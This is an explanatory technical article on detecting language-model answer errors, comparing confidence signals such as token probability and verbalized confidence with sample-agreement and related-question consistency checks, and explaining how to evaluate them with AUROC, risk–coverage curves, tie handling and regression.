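# Do consistency checks catch model errors that confidence misses?

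## The signals and the decision they serve

Error detection, for a language model, means predicting whether a particular answer is wrong without access to the correct answer. The problem arises wherever a program gives a model's output to someone who will act on it, as search assistants, contract-reading tools, and agents that pull figures from financial filings do. The program has to decide what to do with the answer without knowing whether it is correct.

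The system can accept the answer, abstain by telling the user it has no answer, or pass the question on. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the usual destinations as an external check, a stronger model, or a human expert. The choice among these options depends on a detector's score for the answer. The designer sets a threshold, and the system accepts only the answers on the right side of it. In the simplest version, which Khan and Fu (2024) describe in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, the rejection score is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for its own answer, and the system abstains whenever that score exceeds a threshold τ. Moving τ trades coverage (the share of all questions the system answers) against risk (the share of answered questions it gets wrong).

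*Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a simple rule for deciding whether to answer. The model first answers at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next word. It then answers k more times at temperature 1, where it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities. If at least half of the k answers support the first one, the system returns it; otherwise it abstains. The threshold of one half is not mathematically special, and a service that gives drug doses would need a higher one.

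A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so scores that are badly wrong as probabilities can still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 0.617, but the model solved nine problems, a rate of 0.103. Yet a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, but confidence in a finished answer can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match the actual rate of being right, and still tend to rank right answers above wrong ones.

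### Four signals on one question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" It is, but the ChatGPT of 2023 answered that it was not, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it, when neither does. A current model would be unlikely to make this mistake, but the example is simple enough to illustrate all the signals. The answers to the reworded questions below come from that paper. The probabilities are invented for illustration, as are the extra repeats that bring the paper's three to ten.

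Token probability comes first because the model produces it while writing the answer. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. If it opens its answer to a yes-or-no question with "No" and gave that token a probability of 0.98, the signal is 0.98. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of many tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several methods in use, including the likelihood of the full sequence and a version that corrects for length.

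Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "95%". The model can give this number in the same reply as the answer or in one further call. P(True) is a similar measure that shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of "yes", such as 0.90. Models can be better at confirming their right answers than at rejecting their wrong ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a Gemma model asked to verify its own answers confirmed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. A "no" from such a check is strong evidence of error because the model rarely rejects a right answer, but a "yes" is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

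To measure sample agreement, the system asks the same question ten more times and calculates the share of replies that match the answer being checked. If that answer and all ten replies are "No", agreement is 10 out of 10. Semantic entropy is a finer measure. It groups replies by meaning, takes the share p in each group, and computes −Σ p log p. One group gives 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and ten different replies give 2.3. The grouping rule can change the result. Of the three repeats that Zhang, Li and colleagues show, two cited 7 and 13 and the third cited 7 and 19. A comparison of final answers counts all three as agreeing, while a comparison of explanations would have found a discrepancy.

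Checking related-question consistency requires asking new questions. The three in the example are "Is the number 3691 prime?", "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" ChatGPT answered yes to each, which contradicts the original "No". Only this signal points to an error.

| Signal | Value in the example | Extra calls | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
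| Token probability | 0.98 | none | access to the model's probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | 95% | none or one | nothing |
| P(True) | 0.90 | one | access to the model's probabilities |
| Sample agreement | 10 of 10 | ten | a way to tell when two answers match |
| Related-question consistency | 0 of 3 | about ten | valid related questions, and a way to compare answers across them |

The access column matters in practice because, as Wang and Zhang point out, many commercial models are available only through interfaces that do not expose probabilities. A builder using one of these has only the model's stated confidence and whatever further queries can add.

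The last row lists ten calls for only three questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues use one prompt to generate equivalent questions and another, run once per question, to discard any that changed the meaning. The model then answers the remaining questions, and a last prompt compares each new question-and-answer pair with the original pair. With three questions answered once each, that makes 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 calls. The comparison must include the questions because a "No" to "Is 3691 composite?" agrees with a "Yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" Most of this overhead disappears when the answers are plain yes or no and the builder writes the questions by hand.

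Both kinds of consistency check therefore take more computation than token probability. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues for token probability because it requires no extra generation. Token probability may also be at least as strong a signal. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), a confidence score computed from a single pass beat repeated sampling or came within 0.002 AUROC of it on all six pairings of dataset and model.

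### Two things called consistency

The literature uses "consistency" for both of the last two signals, which makes results easy to misread. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that consistency tracks accuracy, where consistency is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) use the word the same way in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, when they hypothesize that a reply is more likely to be correct if it resembles the other replies to the same question. But in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023), a self-consistent model gives equivalent answers to different, equivalent prompts, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) extends the term to edited questions and a model's judgments of its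 own rationales. Some surveys separate the two meanings. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, distinguishes answer-based from question-based methods, though it puts both under the heading of self-consistency.

Repeated answers at temperature 1 come from the same distribution as the first, so their agreement estimates the probability the model puts on that answer. For "Is 3691 a prime number?" the model put 0.98 on "No". The chance that ten independent repeats all come back "No" is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Ten more calls mostly give a noisy estimate of a probability that was already available. Sampling is useful when the probabilities are hidden, or when an answer can be worded in many ways and no single wording's probability represents the total. It cannot expose a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability and repeats every time. Tan, Sun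 and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that errors of this kind stayed about as common, or became slightly more so, as models grew, while errors that vary from sample to sample became rarer.

A model's answer to a different question comes from a different distribution. Its answer to "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" could also have been "No", but the first answer's score of 0.98 doesn't determine whether it would be, so asking the second question can provide new information.

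Rewordings are the mildest sort of related question, and a close rewording is almost the same as sampling the original question again. Logic gives stronger links between questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) writes ten such links as conditions on the probabilities that models assign to events. For example, the forecasts for an event and its negation must sum to 1. If one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both. The wrong answer about 3691 also has logical implications. It implies that 7 divides 3691, so some whole number times 7 must equal 3691. A model asked to do that division has a fair chance of finding that 7 × 527 is 3689.

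### Why a second signal might help

One reason to use consistency checks is that models' stated confidence can be inaccurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models, found that stated confidence averaged 88% while 79% of answers were correct. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right but were right 9.6% of the time. On easy question sets, most of the models were underconfident.

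Results for newer models are mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked flagship models from six laboratories 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents present, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers and was right on 83% of them, so a confidence threshold could do very little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Fable 5's confidence was more informative when the evidence was buried among irrelevant files. It was right 89% of the time at 90 or above, and once in six answers below 60. Under Sánchez's original grading, 72% of wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence of 80 or more, but the grader had marked some correct answers wrong, and a provisional regrading lowered the share to about half.

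Other measurements show the average gap closing or reversing. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by only 0.1 percentage points on one task, telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. Some models tested a month earlier had exceeded 20 points. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types.

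Closing the gap would not remove the need for a second signal. When a perfectly calibrated model is 98% sure, it is wrong one time in fifty. A million such answers would include about 20,000 errors, and confidence cannot separate them from the 980,000 correct answers because all of them have the same confidence. Separating them would take some other information about each answer. Khan and Fu found a cruder form of this problem in a small vision-language model. On familiar questions about images, dropping the 40% with the lowest confidence left nearly perfect accuracy. On adversarial questions and questions that required outside knowledge, dropping half still left an error rate of about 40%. Many of the wrong answers to the adversarial questions had high confidence, and some of these answers changed when the system rephrased the question.

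The other part of the motive is that true answers must be consistent with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes this precise. If the true answers to questions related by P must satisfy a relation Q, and a model's answers to such questions violate Q, then at least one of its answers is wrong. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, and anyone can spot a violation without knowing about football. The violation does not show which answer is wrong, and a set of consistent answers can still all be false.

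The first of these limits matters more for error detection than one might expect. Suppose a model answers each of two equivalent yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors on the two are independent. If the answers disagree, the chance that the original is wrong rises from 10% to 50%. If they agree, it falls to about 1%. But if the second question is harder and the model gets it right only 60% of the time, a disagreement raises the chance that the original is wrong from 10% to just 14%, because the new answer is usually the wrong one. And if whatever misled the model on the first question also misleads it on the second, agreement is no evidence that the original answer is right. The value of a related question therefore depends on how accurately the model answers it and on how often the model's errors on the two questions coincide. Neither can be learned from a single case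 like 3691, which was chosen because it works.

The stakes are highest where people cannot check the answers. Fluri and colleagues studied this situation in chess, where programs are far stronger than any human judge. They rotated or mirrored boards without pawns, which cannot change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, nevertheless changed its evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. These failures were rare, but a beginner could recognise each one. Because such checks work without ground truth, they are also attractive for supervising models in mathematics, law or forecasting.

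It also invites too much trust. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who must accept or reject a claim they could not have produced. They count a follow-up check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model replies. For example, someone who tests a conference schedule against one of its J requirements, picked at random and looked up in fixed records, will catch a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. Asking the same model related questions has no such guaranteed minimum. Its ability to expose errors in individual answers has to be measured on questions whose answers are known. Paleka and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 across forecasters between some consistency checks and forecasting accuracy. But a more consistent forecaster can be better overall even if its inconsistencies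 are little help in predicting which of its forecasts will fail.

A builder needs to know whether inconsistent answers are wrong more often than consistent ones given with the same confidence, and by enough to be worth the extra calls. Inconsistent answers may well be wrong more often overall, but that alone would not justify a second signal, because a model may be inconsistent mainly where its confidence is already low.

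## Measuring whether a second signal adds anything

To measure whether a second signal adds anything, a builder needs questions with known answers. The model answers them, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the system records every signal exactly as it would in use. Some common ways of calculating the result from this data can make a worthless consistency check look useful.

### From a ranking to a risk–coverage curve

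In this example, ten answers are sorted from most to least confident. The fourth, ninth and tenth are wrong, and the other seven are right. The system accepts answers from the top down and stops at its threshold. Each row below shows one possible stopping point.

| Answers accepted | Last one accepted | Wrong so far | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 20% | 0% |
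| 3 | right | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | 1 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | right | 1 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | wrong | 2 | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. Risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at the first error, falls to 12.5% as the system accepts more correct answers, then rises to 30% at full coverage. Every signal's curve ends there, because the system is then accepting every answer and its risk equals the model's error rate. Rejecting answers in arbitrary order gives, on average, a flat line at that height, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as its baseline.

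Raising the confidence threshold can make the remaining answers less accurate. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions, but on only 55.1% of the 30% it was most confident about and 11.3% of its most confident 10%. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, was right on 92.7% of all questions and 98.7% of its most confident 30%.

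AUROC is computed from the same ranking. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer in fourth place ranks above four right ones, and the other two wrong answers rank below all the right ones, so 17 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order and AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

The area under the risk–coverage curve, usually written AURC, is the average of the ten risks in the table. In general, if e(k) is the number of wrong answers among the top k of n,

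AURC = (1/n) × Σ e(k)/k, summed over k from 1 to n.

The AURC here is 0.141, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking, which puts the three wrong answers last, scores 0.065, because a system that answers everything must eventually include its errors. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed subtracting this minimum. The remainder, called the excess AURC, is 0.076 for the ten answers. For a large test set with error rate r, the minimum is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), or 0.021 when a fifth of the answers are wrong.

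When two signals score the same answers, the minimum AURC is the same for both, so subtracting it doesn't change the comparison. The ROC curve, whose area is AUROC, plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one signal's ROC curve is at least as good as another's everywhere if and only if its risk–coverage curve is too. If the curves cross, though, AUROC and AURC can rank the signals differently. Moving the three errors to sixth, seventh and tenth place leaves AUROC at 17/21 but lowers AURC to 0.122, and the system can answer 50% of the questions without a mistake instead of 30%.

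AURC has a weakness of its own. An error in first place raises the risk at every coverage and adds 0.293 to the area by itself, while an error in last place adds 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give an image-classification example in which AURC preferred the method with lower accuracy and a poorer ranking, because the other method had a few errors near the top. Many of those errors were pictures with ambiguous or wrong labels. They propose averaging a different quantity over all thresholds: the share of all questions, including rejected ones, that the system accepts and gets wrong. With accuracy a, this average is

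(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

which gives 0.085 for the original ten answers. Switching to it changed the top three of thirteen methods on five of six datasets.

For a builder who already knows the planned operating point, the risk at the planned coverage, or the coverage at the highest tolerable risk, matters more than any of these areas. The areas are for comparing signals before choosing an operating point. With any of these measures, the grades of the most confident "errors" are worth checking by hand, since a few grading mistakes there can determine which signal looks better.

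### Ties

All of this assumed that no two answers share a score, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) states in its definition of AURC. That assumption rarely holds for the signals in this field, because agreement over five repeats can take only six values and a yes-or-no consistency check only two.

Suppose the top five of the ten answers, four right and one wrong, all have agreement of 5 out of 5. A program that sorts them has to put them in some order, and often it keeps the order in the file. If the wrong answer happens to come first of the five, AUROC comes out at 0.67. If it comes last, AUROC is 0.86. The cure is to give each tied pair half credit:

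AUROC = Pr(right scores higher than wrong) + ½ Pr(the two scores are equal),

which gives 16/21, or 0.76. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, made this correction on 50 arithmetic problems and found that the AUROC of four-sample agreement rose from 0.870 to 0.919, so careless handling can hurt a signal as well as flatter it.

Ties also affect the curve. A threshold accepts all five tied answers or none of them, so the system cannot operate at 40% coverage unless it breaks the tie at random. Suppose m answers, e of them wrong, rank above a tied group of t answers, w of them wrong. With random tie-breaking, accepting k answers with the cutoff inside the group gives an expected risk of (e + (k − m)w/t)/k. For four of the five tied answers this is 20%, whereas breaking the tie by file order could give 0% by luck. In a real case Sethi found, keeping the 30 most consistent of 50 answers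 appeared to give 100% accuracy, but the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers. Random tie-breaking gave 99.17% on average, with possible values from 96.7% to 100%.

Joining the attainable points with straight lines is another mistake, because the lines pass through combinations of risk and coverage that no threshold can achieve. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared five signals by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the same information as the risk–coverage curve. Agreement among four sampled replies ranked first with straight lines, scoring 0.808, but last with steps that hold accuracy constant until the next real threshold, scoring 0.683. Token probability, which rarely produces ties, scored 0.723 with both methods.

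When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, users have few rejection thresholds to choose from. On one sentiment task, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. The system could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but it had to reject 39.7% to reach 98% because there was no threshold in between.

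### A good AUROC with an unreachable target

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. Ninety of the wrong answers rank below every right answer in confidence, and the other ten rank above every right answer. AUROC is 0.90, which most papers would call strong. The lowest possible risk is 10/910, or about 1.1%, at 91% coverage, so a service with a 1% error limit can't use this signal at any threshold. Raising the threshold further increases the error rate, which is 10% among the top 100 answers.

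AUROC hides the problem because it weights every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer equally, and the ten confident errors account for only a tenth of the pairs. Meeting a strict risk target depends almost entirely on those ten errors.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) found a milder form of this in small open models. Semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.844 on trivia questions. But a substantial share of the answers had an entropy near zero because all the repeats agreed in meaning, and this cluster held both right answers and errors that no entropy threshold could separate. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B showed what the paper calls a risk floor, where entropy-based signals could not bring risk down to 15% at any useful coverage. The paper's threshold test is worth copying. The researchers set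 a target risk, chose the loosest threshold that met it on held-out answers, applied that threshold to fresh answers, and measured how far the achieved risk missed the target.

A second signal can be valuable even if it barely changes AUROC, provided it separates right from wrong answers among those the model is most confident in. It can also raise AUROC noticeably by reordering answers the system would have rejected anyway, which doesn't help someone with a strict risk target. Reporting coverage at the target risk alongside AUROC distinguishes these cases.

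### Comparing answers given with equal confidence

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 graded answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The model gave 700 with high confidence (630 right, 70 wrong) and 300 with low confidence (170 right, 130 wrong). Each answer then passes or fails a check against related questions. The table shows two possible checks. The redundant check passes 90% of high-confidence answers and 40% of low-confidence ones, at the same rates for right and wrong answers. The informative check tends to pass right answers and fail wrong ones within each confidence band.

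| Group | Redundant check: right / wrong | Accuracy | Informative check: right / wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, pass | 567 / 63 | 90% | 570 / 30 | 95% |
| High confidence, fail | 63 / 7 | 90% | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| Low confidence, pass | 68 / 52 | 56.7% | 120 / 30 | 80% |
| Low confidence, fail | 102 / 78 | 56.7% | 50 / 100 | 33.3% |
| All that pass | 635 / 115 | 84.7% | 690 / 60 | 92% |
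| All that fail | 165 / 85 | 66% | 110 / 140 | 44% |

Once the confidence band is known, the redundant check's result doesn't change the probability that an answer is right. Passing only shows that the answer was probably a high-confidence one, which was already known from the confidence score. The check still looks useful in the last two rows, where answers that pass are right 84.7% of the time and answers that fail 66% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.61 for pass against fail. A paper could truthfully report these figures as evidence that consistency detects errors. But selecting answers by the check instead of by confidence would lower accuracy. Accepting everything that passes gives 750 answers at 84.7%, while accepting only high-confidence answers gives 700 at 90%, or 750 at about 87.8% if the system adds 50 low-confidence answers picked at random.

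With the informative check, accepting every answer that passes yields 750 answers at 92% accuracy. Compared with the 700 accepted on confidence alone, that is 60 more right answers and ten fewer wrong ones, because the system drops 100 high-confidence answers that are only 60% accurate and adds 150 low-confidence answers that are 80% accurate. The difference is larger if at most 5% of the accepted answers may be wrong. Using confidence alone, the system can't answer anything, because even its high-confidence answers are wrong 10% of the time. Requiring both high confidence and a pass leaves 600 answers at 95% accuracy.

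*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) argues that a new blood test is worth adding to the measurements doctors already take only if it is associated with the disease among patients with similar existing measurements. Similarly, a consistency check adds information beyond confidence only if it is associated with errors among answers with similar confidence.

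*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement across ten repeats could separate 500 right from 500 wrong answers, all in the band where a model had given a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement barely separated them, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, while token probability reached 0.661 and 0.723 within the same band. Confidence therefore still varied considerably among these answers. In a band this wide, a consistency check can look informative merely by tracking that variation. Bands should be as narrow as the number of errors allows, with token probabilities of 0.96 and 0.9999 in different bands.

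*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) controls for task difficulty, rather than confidence, in agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Among easy tasks, success rates were higher when an agent repeated its actions consistently, by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, with no gap for Claude. These gaps show that consistency does more than mark easy tasks, but not whether the agent's own confidence would have given the same warning.

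### Fitting the two detectors

Bands become unwieldy once confidence is a fine-grained number and consistency is a share of several related questions. A logistic regression does the same job without them. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, C its confidence and S its consistency score. The builder fits two models to labelled answers:

- log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁C
- log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S

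If consistency adds nothing given confidence, b₂ is zero apart from noise. Each additional unit of S multiplies the odds of being right by e^b₂. With the redundant check, that factor is 1. With the informative check, a pass multiplies the odds by 12.7 in the high band (from 60:40 to 570:30) and by 8 in the low band, and the regression gives a value between the two. Adding a C × S term lets the factor vary with confidence. Entering token probabilities as log-odds also helps, because raw probabilities bunch up near 1 and a straight line fits them badly. If the confidence term fits badly, the consistency term can make up for some of the poor fit, and the builder would mistake that for added value.

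The builder then scores both models on answers that neither was trained on. Log loss is the average of −log(the probability the model gave to what happened), so a detector that gives an answer a 99% chance of being right scores 4.6 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. For the 1,000 answers, a detector that gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has a log loss of 0.500. Using the accuracy of each confidence band as the probability lowers it to 0.433. Adding the redundant check leaves it at 0.433, while adding the informative check lowers it to 0.357. AUROC, with ties counted as half, rises from 0.72 to 0.84 with the informative check and stays at 0.72 with the redundant one.

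Log loss depends on both ranking and calibration, so the regression should also be fitted to confidence alone. Comparing raw confidence with a fitted combination would attribute to consistency a gain that came from recalibration. Calibration error by itself is a poor measure of a signal's usefulness. On 842 questions for which all their signals were available, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a calibration error of 0.033 for verbalized confidence and 0.068 for sample agreement. Yet sample agreement was twice as good at sorting questions into groups with different accuracy. Verbalized confidence had low calibration error because it stayed close to the average accuracy, much as a forecaster can be well calibrated by predicting the usual weather every day.

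Researchers disagree about which test to run. The likelihood-ratio test compares the two regressions on the data used to fit them. Its statistic is twice the gain in total log-likelihood, which is about 152 for the informative check. Chance alone would produce a value above 6 only one time in twenty. Vickers and colleagues favour this test over comparing AUROCs. In their simulations with 500 patients, a new marker of modest but real value, added to a somewhat stronger one, passed the likelihood-ratio test about 60% of the time and the AUROC comparison about 10% of the time. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that the simulations had misused the AUROC test by running it on the fitting data, when it assumes finished models and fresh data. Used as intended, it gave false positives, where a useless marker passes,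 at close to the expected rate of 5%. The likelihood-ratio test gave too many in small samples, with a rate of 10% for 90 patients and 16 predictors.

The likelihood-ratio test is a quick way to screen for a signal worth pursuing. A builder deploying the combined detector needs the held-out comparison, because it includes any loss in performance from estimating an extra coefficient on limited data. A small change in AUROC does not show that the second signal adds nothing. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (2025) notes that a marker with a clear statistical effect may hardly change AUROC when the baseline is already high.

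Any held-out difference needs an interval around it, and the bootstrap method in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) can be used directly. It draws as many answers as the test set contains, with replacement, scores both detectors on that sample, and records the difference. After a couple of thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Both detectors are scored on the same sample because one with many hard questions lowers both scores. *powerROC* (2025) makes the corresponding point about formulas, that two AUROCs measured on the same cases usually rise and fall together, so the difference is known more precisely than either value.

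Related answers should also be drawn as a group. If twenty test questions concern one company's accounts, the builder should draw whole companies, not individual questions. Sethi, for instance, found that 30 supposedly separate tasks contained only 26 distinct ones, and drew from the 26. The split between fitting and testing should keep related questions together too, because otherwise the regression is fitted to near copies of the questions used to test it.

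The number of errors limits the precision of these measurements, and good models make few. On 60 arithmetic problems with four wrong answers, Sethi measured an AUROC of 0.821 for token probability, with an interval from 0.475 to 1.000. Four errors are also too few to compare two detectors, because even if one caught all four and the other caught none, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125. Reaching the usual 5% level takes six errors that only the first detector catches, and none that only the second catches.

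This sets a minimum size for the test set. Suppose a system using confidence alone answers 70% of questions and gets 1% of those answers wrong. It then makes seven errors per 1,000 questions. Showing that a second signal adds something would take about 860 questions if the signal caught every error, and about 1,700 if it caught half. With a smaller test set, a null result is almost no evidence that the signal adds nothing.

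### Design faults to look for

The faults below can make a redundant check appear successful. All of them can happen by honest mistake, and one study can have several.

The most common and most damaging mistake is using a weak baseline. Suppose the builder of the redundant check had recorded only verbalized confidence, and the model had answered "95%" every time. The baseline AUROC would be 0.5, and the check would raise it to 0.61. The check would seem useful, even though sorting answers into two bands by a better confidence measure would have shown that it added nothing. A weak model can also make a new signal look more useful than it is. Lee (2025), in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, studied programs that fill in missing facts in a database. Lee tested whether counting how often an item had appeared in the same role in the training data improved on a baseline that already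 included several measures of confidence. On one database, adding the counts lowered AURC by 0.093 for a predictor that was right 14% of the time. For a retrained version that was right 46% of the time, the gain was 0.005.

A related-question check that makes ten calls may beat a single token probability only because it makes more calls. To show that the related questions themselves help, a study also has to ask the original question ten times, then compare confidence plus the agreement among those answers with confidence plus the related-question check. A builder also needs the comparison with the single token probability, since it takes only one call. Output limits have to match too. Sethi had to discard one comparison because one method could write 512 tokens and the other only 384.

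Whether a consistency check can flag a model's errors has to be measured answer by answer within that model, but correlations across models are often used as evidence instead. Suppose one model is right on 95% of questions and consistent on 95%, while another is right on 70% and consistent on 70%. Consistency tracks accuracy perfectly across the pair, but within each model the inconsistent answers could be as accurate as the consistent ones. Flagging them would then be no better than flagging answers at random. Consistency can also track accuracy within each model but not across models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 had higher self-agreement than a smaller model in the same family on graduate-level science questions (0.89 against 0.82) but was slightly less accurate (48% against 52%), although higher agreement did go with more right answers within each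 model.

Pooling different kinds of questions misleads in a similar way. If a test mixes easy trivia with hard law questions, a signal that only separates trivia from law will have a respectable AUROC. Lee expresses the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of the AUROC for pairs within a category and the AUROC for pairs that cross categories. In one of his databases, fewer than 2% of the pairs fell within a category, so the pooled AUROC barely measured how well the signal ranked answers of the same kind. Reporting the within-category AUROC, or adding a term for each category to the baseline regression, avoids this problem.

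Tuning thresholds on the test data can make an uninformative signal look useful. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a signal carries no information, the chance that the signal's 20 top-ranked answers contain no error is 0.9 to the twentieth power, about 12%. An analyst who tries ten such signals, or ten settings of one that behave independently, has about a 73% chance of finding at least one with an error-free top 20. These settings include the wording and number of the related questions and the rule for combining the replies. Fitting, choosing the threshold, and reporting the result each need a separate set of answers. Even then, the threshold may not give the same coverage on the test data. Lee chose thresholds that accepted at least 85% of the development questions, and they accepted between 83.7% and 85.8% of the test questions. If two detectors have different coverages, their risks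 are not directly comparable, so the study should match the coverages or report coverage alongside risk.

Coverage calculated on a subset is harder to spot, because each number is correct for the answers it describes. Suppose a system can generate usable related questions for 600 of 1,000 answers, and a study reports 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. If the 80% refers to the 600, the system answers 480 questions, which is 48% of what users asked. The 400 it left out are unlikely to be a random sample. In a small comparison by Ding, verbalized confidence had the best AURC of the three single signals, 0.30 against 0.41 and 0.44, but the program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, while the other signals covered all 50. Ghosh and colleagues also started with signals measured on different sets of questions, then restricted the comparison to the 842 questions that had every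 signal. Matching the questions makes the comparison between signals fair, but the coverage users experience has to be calculated over every question asked. A failed check should be counted the way the deployed system would handle it, either by abstaining or by falling back on confidence alone.

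## Choosing the confidence baseline

Almost any consistency check looks useful when compared with a weak confidence signal, so a builder should find the strongest available confidence signal before testing a check. The choice of signal depends on whether the provider returns token probabilities, whether the model reasons before it answers, and whether the answers are short labels or free text.

### Scoring the tokens of an answer

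Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge with "It opened in 1931" and gives its four tokens (counting the year as one) probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.60. Combining these into one score takes no more model calls, but the usual formulas give quite different scores.

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.58 |
| Length-corrected probability | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.87 |
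| Mean token probability | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n | 0.89 |
| Minimum token probability | smallest of the pᵢ | 0.60 |

Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer. An answer of twenty tokens at 0.97 each scores 0.54, below the bridge answer, even though every token in it is likely. The two averages can hide one unlikely token among many likely ones. Ten more tokens at 0.99 would raise the mean for the bridge answer to 0.96 without making the year any more certain. The minimum picks out the unlikely token, but the uncertainty may only be about wording. A model that could as easily have begun "The bridge opened" gives "It" a low probability, however likely it is to get the year right.

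For short answers, scoring only the answer tokens, such as an option letter, a class label or a year, avoids most of this trouble. Merdjanovska and colleagues do this for classification, averaging the log-probabilities when a label has more than one token.

P(True), the model's yes-or-no check of its own answer, requires one more call with a single token of output. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" excludes the probability the model gave to other replies. P(True) suits free text because the score comes from one token, whatever the answer's length or wording.

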